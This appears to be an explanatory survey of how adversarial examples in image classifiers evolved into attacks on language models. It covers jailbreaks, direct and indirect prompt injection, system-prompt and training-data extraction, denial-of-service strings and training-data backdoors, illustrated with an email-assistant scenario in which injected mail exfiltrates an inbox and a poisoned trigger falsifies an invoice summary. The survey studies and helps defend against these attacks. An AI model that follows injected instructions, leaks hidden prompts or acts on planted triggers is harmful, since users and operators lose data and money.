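# Why adversarial examples evolved into jailbreaks, prompt injection and other LLM security problems

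## Adversarial examples in image classifiers, and how language models take input

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine-learning model behave wrongly. For most of the 2010s, the typical example was a photograph whose pixel values the attacker had changed too slightly for a person to notice. An image classifier, a program that assigns each picture to one of a fixed set of classes, misclassified the photograph, often with high confidence. Since about 2022, much of the research on adversarial examples has moved to large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, and to agents, which are language models that act through tools such as a browser, an email account or a command line.

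Attacks on language models usually have names other than "adversarial examples". A jailbreak is a user's input that gets a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse. Prompt injection occurs when a model follows instructions in untrusted text, against the wishes of the user or operator. Other attacks extract text that an operator meant to hide, or trigger behaviour that someone suppressed or planted during training.

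Researchers disagree about how adversarial examples relate to attacks on language models. Some see the same weakness in a new kind of model. Others blame the way developers train language models, or a system design that mixes instructions with data. Still others think the research problem itself has changed. All of them compare the newer attacks with the work on classifiers, because that work had exact definitions and a simple way to measure results.

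### Evasion before deep learning

Attackers were fooling learned classifiers well before anyone tried it on deep networks. *Wild Patterns* (Biggio and Roli, 2017), a history of the field, traces the research to 2004, when Nilesh Dalvi and colleagues, and soon afterwards Daniel Lowd and Christopher Meek, studied how spammers could evade filters. A simple filter gave each word a weight, high for words common in spam and low for words common in ordinary mail, and blocked any message whose total weight passed a threshold. Spammers lowered the total by misspelling the high-weight words and adding low-weight ones. A few such changes could get a message through while leaving it readable.

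In 2005 spammers began putting their messages in attached pictures, where text filters could not find them. Filter makers responded by checking for signatures of known spam pictures and using software to read text from images. Spammers then covered the pictures with random noise, much as websites distort letters to keep out bots.

Biggio, Corona and colleagues turned this kind of trickery into a general procedure in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (2017, first presented in 2013). They attacked detectors of malicious PDF files. Each detector counted how often each of about 100 keywords describing a file's structure appeared, then turned the counts into a score that was negative for legitimate files and positive for malicious ones. The attack started from a malicious file and looked for the version with the lowest score within a set distance of the original. It did this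 by following the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as each input value changes. Training uses gradients to adjust a model's weights, whereas this kind of attack uses them to adjust the input while the weights stay fixed.

Removing an object from a PDF tends to corrupt the file, so the attacker could only add keywords. Adding 5 to 10 was almost always enough to get a malicious file past a linear classifier with a 0.5% false positive rate. An attacker who could not inspect the detector did nearly as well by training a substitute on 100 files labelled by the detector, then designing the changes to fool the substitute.

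Neural networks at first looked much harder to evade. Small changes to most malicious files barely changed the network's score, so the attack had no useful gradient to follow. When the researchers added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, the attack worked far better. Part of the networks' apparent resistance had come from the weakness of the first attack. Many people who later proposed defences for image classifiers also mistook a weak attack for a resistant model.

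### The classical problem

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013), Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues named adversarial examples and showed that deep image classifiers have them too. For each picture, they searched for the smallest change that would make the network output a class they chose. They always found such a change, and it was hard to see. In one set of examples, AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every altered picture an ostrich.

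They also found that an attack built on one model can succeed against a different model, which is called transfer. In a test on handwritten digits, a network with two layers of 100 units misclassified 20.3% of the adversarial examples built against a larger network, with two layers of 200 units. The smaller network made no errors when the digits were altered with random noise of a larger size. Examples built against the smaller network fooled the larger one only 6.6% of the time.

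Later work mostly fixed the size of the change and looked for the worst damage within it. Take an input *x* with correct label *y*, and a loss *L*, a number that grows as the model's output moves away from the correct label. The attacker looks for the change *d* that solves this problem:

maximise *L*(*x* + *d*, *y*), subject to |*d*ᵢ| ≤ *e* for every input value *i*

The change *d* is the perturbation, and *e* is the bound on it. For small colour pictures the usual bound is 8/255. An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, so each value can move by up to eight steps, about 3% of the range. The problem needs some limit to make sense. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that replacing a picture of a cat with a picture of a dog is not an interesting attack. A small bound keeps the picture looking the same, so a changed label must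 be a mistake. The bound may not describe what real attackers do.

A threat model states what the attacker wants, knows and can change. The formula specifies what the attacker wants and can change, but not what the attacker knows. With white-box access, the attacker sees the model's weights and gradients and can use them to work on the problem directly. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, and must either probe it with many queries or build the attack on a substitute model and rely on it transferring to the target. Biggio and Roli caution that "black-box" rarely means total ignorance. Someone attacking an animal classifier, for example, knows that the inputs are pixels and that the training data contained pictures of animals.

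Why should invisible changes have any effect? Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, answered with the arithmetic of a linear classifier, which, like the old spam filter, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, makes a convenient example. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels and three colour values per pixel, which gives 3,072 inputs, here scaled to lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the weights have a mean absolute size of 0.01. To lower the score, the attacker subtracts 8/255 from every input with a positive weight and adds 8/255 to every input with a negative one. All 3,072 changes then push the same way, and the score moves by

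3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96

A picture that scored 0.5 now scores −0.46. If the classifier converts scores to probabilities with the usual logistic function, the probability it gives the right class falls from 62% to 39%, so the label changes even though no pixel looks different.

Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out. If every weight were exactly 0.01 in size and the direction of each change were random, the score would typically move by only about 0.017, some 55 times less than in the worst case. This is why a classifier can cope well with noise and still fail under attack. The worst-case change in the score also grows with the number of input values. A picture of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so with the same weights and the same limit on each change, the score could move by about 47.

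Goodfellow and colleagues argued that designers build deep networks, which are nonlinear overall, from nearly linear parts because such networks are easier to train. If so, a simple attack should work, in which the attacker computes the gradient of the loss once and then moves every input value by *e* in whichever direction raises the loss. They named this the fast gradient sign method. On handwritten digits, with *e* set to 0.25, a large value, it made one type of network misclassify 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

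The success of a one-step attack supports the linear account but does not settle the matter. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) still describes the origins of adversarial examples as mysterious, and offers a geometric explanation. The inputs that an ordinary CIFAR-10 network confidently assigns to a class such as "cat" spread over about 3,060 of the 3,072 dimensions, while real pictures of any one class occupy about 10 by the same measure. A region that spans nearly every dimension lies close to every picture in the space, including pictures of dogs and aeroplanes.

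### Adversarial training, and where image robustness stands

The most widely studied defence is adversarial training, which attacks the model during training and teaches it the correct labels for the attacked inputs. Goodfellow and colleagues tried this with their one-step attack, and the error rate under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) found that, with larger bounds on the size of the perturbation, a network trained on one-step attacks learned to resist those attacks but had no resistance to one that took several steps.

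They restated the task as a min-max problem, in which *θ* stands for the model's weights:

minimise over *θ* the average, over all training pairs (*x*, *y*), of the maximum of *L*(*θ*, *x* + *d*, *y*) over every *d* with |*d*ᵢ| ≤ *e*

The inner maximum is the attacker's problem described earlier, and the outer minimum is the trainer's problem of finding weights for which even the worst allowed change does little harm. The formula specifies in advance what the defence should withstand. A model with a small worst-case loss would resist every attack within the bound, including attacks not yet invented.

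Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so Mądry and colleagues approximated it with projected gradient descent. The procedure starts at a random point within the bound, takes a small step in the direction that raises the loss, moves any value outside the bound back to its edge, and repeats. For CIFAR-10, they ran seven such steps on each picture before each weight update. Restarting the attack from many different points gave nearly the same loss each time, which they took as evidence that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

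The resulting network classified 87.3% of ordinary test pictures correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture without adversarial training. Under a 20-step white-box attack at 8/255, its accuracy fell to 45.8%. Its accuracy was 64.2% under attacks transferred from a separately trained copy and about 86% under attacks transferred from an ordinary network. Mądry and colleagues called the white-box figure "still far from satisfactory" but thought robust networks might be within reach.

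Researchers now compare defences on RobustBench, a public leaderboard that attacks every submitted network in the same way. Its main measure is robust accuracy, the share of test pictures classified correctly under every change the bound allows. No one can check every change, so the leaderboard uses AutoAttack, a fixed set of white-box and black-box attacks, and counts a picture as safe if all of them fail. The resulting figure is an upper limit on robust accuracy, since a better attack could lower it.

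Adversarial training has raised robust accuracy but lowered accuracy on unaltered pictures. Salvatore and colleagues tested an ordinary network with 94.78% accuracy on unaltered CIFAR-10 pictures, and its robust accuracy at 8/255 was zero. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, July 2026) reviewed the 98 adversarially trained networks that RobustBench lists for this test, all published between 2018 and 2024. Their average AutoAttack score was 53.44%, and the highest was 75.28%, from a network with 93.6% accuracy on unaltered pictures. The best ordinary classifier reaches 99.5% on unaltered pictures, so the most robust network makes about thirteen times as many mistakes on them, and it still fails on a quarter of pictures under attack. On ImageNet, a collection of larger and more varied photographs, 30 robust networks averaged 46.69% at half the CIFAR-10 bound.

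Even this narrow problem remains unsolved after more than a decade of work. These perturbations don't fool people, and Salvatore and colleagues judge current networks "nowhere near as robust as human vision".

### What a language model takes in

Before a language model processes text, software splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The model then looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter but can't make a similarly small change to a token. The gradient still exists, because the model computes with embeddings, but a small step along it usually ends at a point that corresponds to no token, so nobody can type it. The attacker has to try replacing whole tokens instead. Llama 2, an open model that Meta released in 2023, has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁰ different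 strings of 20 tokens.

Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, showed how much protection a model gets from accepting only tokens. They bypassed the tokens and altered the embeddings of Llama 2's 7-billion-parameter chat version directly, using a gradient method much like those for images and with no limit on the size of the change. The model began a compliant answer to every harmful request in their test set, and the search ran several orders of magnitude faster than searches over actual tokens. This attack requires a copy of the model's weights. A company that hosts its model behind a website accepts only text, so attackers must find real tokens, either by hand or with the automated searches that appeared in 2023.

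Classifiers and language models also differ in their output. A classifier returns one label from a list, and anyone can check it against the correct answer. A language model produces one token at a time and adds each to its own input before producing the next, so the opening words of an answer affect everything after them. Schwinn and colleagues relied on the tendency of models to continue complying once they have begun. Attacks on language models are also harder to score, because someone must decide whether free text is harmful. Early studies searched the answer for set phrases. Later ones mostly use another language model to decide, and Rando and colleagues note that many of these automatic judges count any answer that isn't a refusal as a success, even a harmless one.

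An image classifier also takes no instructions. Its developers fixed the task during training and the pixels are only data, whereas a language model takes its task from the same text that carries the data. When someone uses a chatbot, the software assembles a single sequence of tokens. The sequence starts with the system prompt, which contains the operator's standing instructions and which users normally don't see. The conversation follows and, in an agent, so do tool results such as a web page, an email or the contents of a file. Special tokens label each part's role as system, user, assistant or tool. Developers train models to give some roles more authority than others, but that priority is a learned tendency. The model processes the whole sequence with the same weights, and nothing in the ordinary design prevents a sentence in a web page from working as a command.

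The attacker therefore need not be the user. In indirect prompt injection, a third party places the injection in content the model reads, and the victim may be the user who asked the agent for help. In the classical problem one attacker supplied the whole input, whereas here several parties contribute to the same input and may want different things.

The last difference is that developers train language models to refuse some requests. A model first learns to predict how text continues, using large amounts of text from which it also picks up facts and skills, including dangerous ones. Developers then tune it on example conversations, some of which show an assistant turning down a harmful request. In a further stage, people or other models choose the better of two answers, and training makes the model more likely to produce answers like the chosen ones. This training makes refusals likely after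 certain inputs, but the knowledge needed to answer generally stays in the model's weights. A jailbreak is an input that stops a refusal from being the likely output.

Such an input can look ordinary. The "Do Anything Now" prompts, among the best-known early jailbreaks, asked the model in plain English to play a character without rules. They spread widely on forums such as Reddit, according to Galinkin and Sablotny (2025) in *Improved Large Language Model Jailbreak Detection via Pretrained Embeddings*. The attacker also has no original input to stay close to. Image attacks are bounded because a picture of a cat should keep its label after a small change, but the developer of a language model wants no harmful answers whatever the prompt, so researchers almost always let the attacker write anything.

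### Chronology, 2013 to 2023

- 2013: Biggio and colleagues use gradients to get malicious PDF files past learned detectors.
- December 2013: Szegedy and colleagues name adversarial examples and show that they transfer between image networks.
- December 2014: Goodfellow and colleagues publish the linear explanation and the fast gradient sign method.
- June 2017: Mądry and colleagues state adversarial training as a min-max problem.
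- 2020: RobustBench starts to rank robust image classifiers under one standard set of attacks.
- March 2022: OpenAI describes InstructGPT, a version of its GPT-3 model that it tuned on human demonstrations and rankings.
- September 2022: the programmer Simon Willison names prompt injection, after Riley Goodside shows publicly that user text can override the instructions of a GPT-3 application.
- November 2022: OpenAI releases ChatGPT, and users share jailbreaks within days.
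- December 2022: the first "Do Anything Now" prompts appear on Reddit.
- June 2023: Nicholas Carlini and colleagues report that automated text attacks struggle against chat models, while altered images succeed against models that also accept pictures.
- July 2023: Andy Zou and colleagues publish an automated text attack that, as Schwinn and colleagues recount, transfers from small open models to the largest commercial ones.
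- December 2023: Anay Mehrotra and colleagues use one language model to write jailbreaks for another.

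## Who attacks whom, and what attackers want

A deployed language model usually involves several parties. The model developer trains it and decides what it should refuse. An application operator, such as a bank or a software company, builds a product on the model and writes the system prompt. The user types requests. Third parties write the web pages, emails and documents that the model reads while it works. People also wrote the training data, and most of them have no dealings with the developer. One organisation can hold two of these roles. OpenAI, for example, is both the developer and the operator of ChatGPT.

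Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *SoK*, used several vendors' documents to rank how far a model should trust each party. The developer's safety rules come first, then the operator's instructions, then the user's messages. Web pages, tool results, uploaded files and text the user quotes from elsewhere have no authority. Lower-ranked text should never override a higher-ranked instruction, however official it sounds. Vendors differ on details, such as how much weight a model should give its own earlier answers. Most attacks on language models are attempts to break this ranking.

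### Malicious users and malicious third parties

Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023) described two kinds of attacker in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* A malicious user tries to make the model break its developer's principles, for instance by getting it to explain how to build a bomb. The user is the only person who reads the conversation, so the attack needn't look innocent. A malicious third party attacks an honest user through indirect prompt injection. For example, a hostile message might cause an assistant that reads and writes email to leak the user's mail. They noted that this attacker may face stricter limits, because a user who spots a page of strange symbols in an email may delete it before the assistant reads it.

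Carlini and colleagues wanted their experiments to measure how badly safety training could fail, and were mostly not modelling a particular attacker. They chose toxic language as the goal mainly because a program can check for it by searching the output for listed words, and a goal chosen because it is easy to score may not be one that any real attacker has.

Their two settings also leave out the operator. A customer who talks a car dealer's chatbot into promising a refund is a malicious user, but breaks the dealer's rules and perhaps none of the developer's. This is direct prompt injection, in which the untrusted text is the user's own message.

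The table gives the usual case for eight attacks. "Queries" means that the attacker only has to send inputs and read the outputs.

| Attack | Attacker | Victim | What the attacker controls | Access needed | Does stealth matter? | How to check success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image misclassification | Whoever supplies the picture | Whoever relies on the label | Pixel values, within a bound | Weights, or queries, or a substitute model | Yes, people should not notice the change | Compare the output with the correct label |
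| Jailbreak | User | Developer, and anyone the output helps to harm | The user's messages | Queries; weights help automated searches | Little, unless someone monitors use | A person, word list or model judges the answer |
| Direct prompt injection | User | Operator | The user's messages | Queries | Little, unless someone monitors use | See whether the system broke the operator's instructions |
| Indirect prompt injection | Third party | Usually the user | A web page, email, file or tool result | A way to place text where the model will read it | Often, since the user or a filter may spot it | See whether the system did what the planted text asked |
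| System prompt extraction | User | Operator | The user's messages | Queries | Little | Compare the output with the real prompt |
| Training data extraction | User | People whose data the model learned, and the developer | The user's messages | Queries | Little | Match the output against known training text |
| Backdoor activation | Whoever planted the trigger, or learned of it | Developer, operators and users | Training data or weights, then an input with the trigger | Influence over training, then queries or placed text | Yes, the model must seem normal without the trigger | Compare behaviour with and without the trigger |
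| Resource exhaustion | User or third party | Operator, and users who have to wait | Messages, or content the model reads | Queries, or a way to place text | Varies | Measure output length, time or cost |

*Beware EviLLM* (2026), a paper on making language models write vulnerable code, notes that in many cases the victim of a jailbreak can't be identified. The user gets what they asked for, and any harm comes later, to someone outside the conversation. An indirect injection usually has an identifiable victim, the person whose assistant followed the injected instructions.

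Attackers also differ in whom they need to hide from. A jailbreaker doesn't need to hide the attack from the user but may want to hide it from the operator, who can log conversations and ban accounts. Third parties hide an injection by putting it in a part of the page that people don't see, encoding it, or planting a short instruction that sends the model to a second page containing the rest.

### Prompt injection and jailbreaking as terms

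Willison (2024), who had named prompt injection two years earlier, complained that people kept using the term for jailbreaks. In a post titled *Prompt injection and jailbreaking are not the same thing*, he defined prompt injection as an attack on an application that joins untrusted text to a trusted prompt, so an application that never joins the two isn't vulnerable to it. He named it after SQL injection, an older attack in which a website pastes a visitor's input into a database command and the database runs part of that input as code. He defined jailbreaking as an attempt to get past the safety filters built into the model itself.

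Willison also thought that jailbreaking and prompt injection carried different stakes. A jailbreak usually produced an embarrassing screenshot, and at worst could help a user commit a crime they could not have committed without the model. He knew of no such crime in March 2024, but models have become far more capable since, so that part of his comparison is less reliable now. The damage from prompt injection depends on what the application can do. A hijacked translation tool might talk like a pirate, while an email assistant could send an attacker the user's password reset emails.

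OWASP, a non-profit that publishes lists of the main software risks, instead treats jailbreaking as a form of prompt injection in its entry *LLM01:2025 Prompt Injection*. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the weaker claim that jailbreaking "can be a subclass or goal of prompt injection". Sander Schulhoff, who ran the HackAPrompt attack competition, writes in Learn Prompting's *Prompt Injection vs. Jailbreaking* that he also used to think of jailbreaking as a subset of prompt injection. He changed his mind after an online discussion that included Willison.

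Even people who distinguish prompt injection from jailbreaking use different criteria. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) distinguishes them by the attacker's objective, which is to hijack the system's task in prompt injection and to produce content that breaks a policy in jailbreaking. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) also considers who the attacker is, typically the user in a jailbreak.

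Damianakis and Psounis offer the most workable distinction between jailbreaks and prompt injection. They define a jailbreak by its goal, which is to get content that the model's safety training should block, and prompt injection by its method, which is to override a trusted instruction. A single attack can therefore be both. Forcing a support bot to recommend a competitor is only an injection. Getting forbidden content from a model that has no system prompt is only a jailbreak, because there is no trusted instruction to override.

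Some attacks are still hard to classify. On 30 August, Willison (2026) accepted a reader's objection that an attack on a coding agent was not a classic prompt injection, because the model never followed instructions from the malicious website.

The term people use affects which defence they try. Willison warned against buying a "prompt injection" detector trained on jailbreaks. Such a filter might catch a request for a napalm recipe disguised as a grandmother's bedtime story. It could easily miss an email that asks the assistant to find the latest sales figures and forward them to an outside address, because nothing in the wording is harmful. The same request from the user would be ordinary work, so the defence has to depend on who wrote it.

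Conversely, labelling each piece of text with its source does little against a jailbreak typed by the user, because the user is entitled to give instructions and the problem is what the user wants. The OWASP entry puts both attacks under one heading, but it recommends safeguards in the system prompt and input handling for prompt injection, and continual updates to the model's training and safety mechanisms for jailbreaking.

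No defence completely separates jailbreaks from prompt injection. Operators put some safety rules in the system prompt, as OpenAI did for image generation in ChatGPT, and a prompt injection can override those rules. Automated jailbreaks can also defeat AI filters meant to detect injections.

### A catalogue of goals

In the classical image problem, the attacker wanted either any wrong label or one particular wrong label. Damianakis and Psounis state the corresponding problem for prompt injection in a form that leaves the goal open:

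find the text *x* that maximises the probability that *J*(*R*, *O*) is true

Here *R* is the model's response after the attacker has placed *x* in the user's message or in outside data, *O* is the attacker's objective, and *J* is a judge that decides whether the response achieves it. The formula uses a probability because a language model picks its words partly at random. Researchers must choose *O* themselves, and for the first few years they mostly chose getting past safety training.

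In *Coercing LLMs to do and reveal (almost) anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) set out to study a wider range of attacker goals. They mainly attacked the 7-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2, using its weights and an automated search for tokens that would produce a chosen output. For most attacks, the success rate given here is the average share of the target text that appeared in each of 50 sampled answers.

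- Extraction: one string made the model repeat its system prompt, despite an instruction never to reveal it. The string worked on prompts that had played no part in the search, with a success rate of 90.4%. A version that also tried to email the prompt to the attacker, through an imaginary email tool, reached 54.7%.
- Misdirection: a string of Chinese characters, which a user might innocently paste in for translation, made the model return a web address of the attacker's choice. Another attack made a car dealer's chatbot offer a full refund, which its system prompt forbade, with a success rate of 100%.
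- Denial of service: a string of 64 tokens made the model produce extremely long answers.
- Control: strings of 16 tokens made the model end the conversation immediately, whatever had come before.
- Jailbreaking: a string with no letters in it got the model to agree to harmful requests.

They also made the model recite an arbitrary list of numbers. Doing so broke no safety rule, so safety training can't fully explain such attacks. The success rates come from a small model released in 2023 and are weak evidence about current commercial systems. The more lasting finding is that the same search method worked for very different goals, with little changed except the target text.

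The denial-of-service attack is a form of resource exhaustion, where the attacker tries to run up the operator's costs, tie up its processors or use up a quota so that other people can't get service. Geiping and colleagues searched for text that would make Llama 2 repeat a greeting 24 times. The model then went on to produce gibberish instead of stopping. Its average answer grew from the usual 128 tokens to 6,019, and the longest was 7,382.

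Geiping and colleagues point out that capping the length of answers would have contained the damage. Operators can also limit how many requests each user sends. Agents are harder to protect this way, because one request can set off many model calls. A third party can exploit this by planting an instruction to complete some long task before answering, which makes the user wait and the operator pay for the work.

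Researchers have paid little attention to attacks that disrupt service. Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues (2026), in *Talk is (Not) Cheap*, used a language model to catalogue attacks from 932 papers published between 2023 and mid-2026. They found only 49 papers that covered service disruption, and none of the six benchmarks they examined tests for it, although they cite published work that increased token use 46-fold.

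The same catalogue gives a rough measure of how attackers' goals have changed. Iyer and colleagues counted 2,521 distinct attacks and sorted them by what the attacker needed to achieve. Attacks that succeed by getting harmful output past a model's safeguards fell from 92% of the total in the second half of 2023 to 74% in the first half of 2026. Attacks that need the system to take an action, such as misusing a tool, rose from 5% to 16%. These figures cover only attacks that researchers wrote about, so they don't show what criminals were doing. The papers also came from a database with no published rules for inclusion. Still, the trend fits the spread of agents, which can take actions an attacker might want.

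### The NIST taxonomy

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) sets out the current taxonomy of attacks from NIST, the US standards agency. It classifies them by the type of system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It treats "predictive AI", which includes image classifiers, separately from "generative AI", which includes language models.

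Attacks on both predictive and generative AI can have three kinds of goal. An attack on availability stops other people from getting timely and reliable service. An attack on integrity makes the system produce what the attacker wants instead of doing its job, such as by misclassifying an image. An attack on privacy obtains restricted information, such as training data, model weights or a user's files. For generative AI, Vassilev and colleagues add a fourth goal, misuse enablement, which means getting around the owner's limits on how a system is used. Jailbreaks are attacks of this kind. Language models are more useful to misuse than a classifier that can only return one of ten labels, because they can write phishing emails or explain how to make a weapon.

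The taxonomy also lists four main capabilities of attackers on generative systems:

- Query access lets an attacker send inputs and read outputs.
- Resource control lets an attacker change documents or web pages that the model will read.
- Training data control lets an attacker add or alter some of the examples the model learns from.
- Model control lets an attacker change the weights, either directly or through a public service for customising a model. Someone with this much control can train the refusals away and has no need of a jailbreak.

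Vassilev and colleagues separate attackers' goals from their capabilities, so one technique can appear under several goals. For example, an attacker who controls a web page could use indirect prompt injection to switch off an assistant's search tool (an attack on availability), falsify a summary (integrity) or leak a document (privacy). A defence that blocks outgoing data would stop only the leak.

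The taxonomy uses "direct prompting attack" for any attack a user makes through queries, including jailbreaks and direct prompt injection. Its glossary therefore treats every jailbreak as an attack by a user. Yet its discussion of indirect injection lists jailbreaking among the techniques available to third parties, so even a standards agency uses the term inconsistently. Damianakis and Psounis compared 44 earlier taxonomies, standards and labelling schemes, and found that the main standards agree on little beyond the split between direct and indirect attacks.

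### One email assistant, three attackers

Suppose a company uses another firm's model to build its staff an assistant that can search, summarise and send email. The company is the operator, its employees are the users, and anyone who knows an employee's email address is a third party whose text the model may read.

A hostile employee might want a convincing phishing email to send to the company's customers. If the model's safety training covers such requests, the employee needs a jailbreak. The model developer is the first line of defence because it controls that training, though the company can add filters and suspend the employee's account. The same employee might instead try to get the assistant to reveal a colleague's messages, which the system prompt forbids. That would be a direct prompt injection, which the company is responsible for preventing. The simplest protection is to let the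 assistant open only the mailbox of the person using it. Even a fully hijacked assistant could then show the employee only what they could already read.

A hostile sender wants the contents of the mailbox. Geiping and colleagues describe an email that gets the assistant to copy the whole inbox into a message to the attacker and then delete the evidence. Vassilev and colleagues describe another that makes the assistant send the same malicious text to all the user's contacts, spreading like a computer worm. The employee only has to ask for a summary of the morning's mail to trigger either attack. Damianakis and Psounis cite a similar weakness in a commercial product, Microsoft 365 Copilot, where a flaw called EchoLeak let an attacker extract data without the user clicking on anything. In the records that Damianakis and Psounis collected from two public attack contests, one of them about email,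 only about 2% of distinct submissions achieved their objective. But a sender can keep trying, and may need to succeed only once.

The company is mostly responsible here because it chose to let one model both read strangers' messages and send mail. Vassilev and colleagues suggest dividing this work between models with different permissions. The developer can help by training the model to ignore instructions in emails, but Vassilev and colleagues caution that current measures don't give full protection.

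An attacker who poisons the training set starts much earlier. Developers often tune models on examples from many people, and the attacker contributes examples that pair a rare phrase with a false summary. Months later, a company that uses the model receives an invoice containing the phrase, and its assistant describes the invoice as already approved. The attacker wants a fraudulent payment, and every other business that uses the model is exposed to the same trick. The invoice contains no instructions, so a filter for prompt injection would not flag it.

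Only the developer can prevent this, by checking where its training data came from and filtering out suspicious examples, although a few poisoned ones are very hard to find in a large collection. If the company has tuned the model further on its own old emails, it shares the responsibility, because hostile senders may have written some of them. Either way, the company can limit the damage by having someone check each invoice against the original order before paying.

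## Extracting hidden information and unlocking hidden behaviour

Researchers usually measure an attack on an image classifier by how much accuracy the model loses, but this measure can't capture two families of attacks on language models. In extraction, the attacker uses a model's outputs to learn something that its developer or operator wanted to keep private, and every output may be correct. In attacks on hidden behaviour, the attacker tries to make the model do something it can do but normally doesn't, either because its developer suppressed the behaviour or because someone planted it.

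### System prompts

By 2023 people were posting what they said were the system prompts of Bing Chat and GitHub Copilot Chat. Outsiders couldn't tell whether the text was real, because a language model asked for its prompt may make up a plausible one.

Zhang, Carlini and Ippolito (2023), in *Effective Prompt Extraction from Language Models*, got round this by attacking prompts they already knew. Their attacker can send about 100 messages to a service and read the replies, but has no other access. They wrote five requests for the text earlier in the conversation, and GPT-4 paraphrased these into 100 more. Recovering one prompt cost less than $1 on GPT-4. An extraction counted as a success if the guess *g* contained at least 90% of the tokens of the real prompt *p*, in the same order:

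length of the longest common subsequence of *p* and *g* ÷ length of *p* ≥ 0.9

Across three collections of prompts, the average success rate ranged from 67.9% for Alpaca-7B, a small open model, to 95.2% for the largest Llama 2 chat model. For GPT-4 it was 86.0%. GPT-4 and Llama 2 mark where the system prompt ends and the user's message begins, but this didn't protect the system prompt.

A real attacker cannot check an extracted prompt against the true one. Zhang and colleagues reasoned that if several differently worded requests produce the same text, the model is probably copying that text from its prompt rather than inventing it. They trained a small language model on 16,000 extractions to estimate from this agreement how much of the true prompt each extraction contained. When the small model classified an extraction as genuine, it was right more than 90% of the time for five of the models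 they attacked, and about 80% of the time for Alpaca-7B. The recovered prompt also helps to identify the model behind a service. The researchers gave the same prompt to six candidate models, compared their answers with the service's, and picked the right model for 71.7% of 60 test services.

In *Just Ask*, Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) built an automated agent that chose among 28 conversational strategies and learned which ones worked on each target, with 20 attempts per model. They counted an attack as successful based only on whether its extractions were similar enough to one another. By that test, it succeeded against all 41 commercial models they tried.

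This 100% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a model can give the same false account of itself every time, and 26.8% of the models named the wrong developer. Most of the recovered prompts described a helpful, honest and harmless assistant, a description the models could have learned in training. The evidence is better for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, where the attack recovered one prompt with a similarity of 0.94 to a copy that others had taken from the software package.

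Zheng and colleagues also tested defences on four models with known prompts. An instruction not to reveal the prompt lowered extraction quality by only 6.0%. Adding a description of likely attacks to the prompt lowered it by 18.4%.

Longer system prompts are harder to recover. Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting System Prompt of LLM Services in Complex (Agentic) Settings*, assembled 150 prompts at five levels of complexity, from personas of about 100 tokens to commercial prompts of more than 4,000. An older attack did worse as the prompts grew more complex, and also when the service showed only its final answer, without the reasoning and tool calls that led to it.

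Li and colleagues also found that ROUGE-L, a standard measure of word overlap, can score a guess with the opposite meaning above one with the right meaning. One of their sample prompts tells an agent to access the user's calendar and summarise coming events. A guess that tells the agent to *refuse* to do these things scores 84 out of 100, while a guess with the right meaning in a different format scores 27. The reversed guess would also pass the 90% test above, since it contains all but one of the original's words.

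Some operators treat their system prompts as property to be kept secret. People sell prompts on marketplaces, and a company that builds on someone else's model may have little else that a competitor couldn't get. Secrecy also has some security value. Zheng and colleagues give the example of a prompt that allows detailed answers in an "educational context". An attacker who reads it learns to pretend to have an educational purpose. Li and colleagues measured how much a stolen prompt raises the success rate of a later attack, such as a prompt injection. By that measure, their extraction method beat earlier ones by an average of 30.5% on agents that operate phones, websites and computers, but by only 6.0% on a chatbot.

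Anthropic published a version of Claude 3's system prompt, so Zhang and colleagues could check their attack against a real prompt. Extraction works often enough that operators should assume a determined user can read the system prompt, and should keep passwords out of it.

### Training data

Research on leaks of training data began with a narrower attack called membership inference. The attacker already has a record and wants to know whether a model was trained on it. If a hospital trained a model only on the records of its cancer patients, learning that someone's record was in the training set would reveal that the person had cancer.

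Models usually predict text they trained on better than text they haven't seen, but some text is easy to predict anyway. In a strong attack, the attacker therefore trains many reference models, some with a given record and some without, and checks which group the target model resembles. This takes a lot of compute for large models. Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025), in *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, did it for models of up to 1 billion parameters, using more than 20 billion tokens of web text to train the reference models. The attack worked, but in practical settings it ranked a random member of the training set above a random non-member less than 70% of the time (an AUC below 0.7). Guessing would do so 50% of the time.

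Membership in the training data is harder to define for language models than for image classifiers. Rando and colleagues point out that an image classifier learns from a fixed list of separate pictures, while a language model learns from much of the internet, where the same passage may appear many times in slightly different forms. A model may have learned every sentence of an article from other copies, even if a particular copy was not in its training data.

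In training data extraction, the attacker tries to get a model to produce a training record that the attacker doesn't already have. In a 2021 attack on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, researchers prompted the model with short scraps of web text, then searched Google by hand to check whether its outputs already existed. They confirmed about 600 memorised examples.

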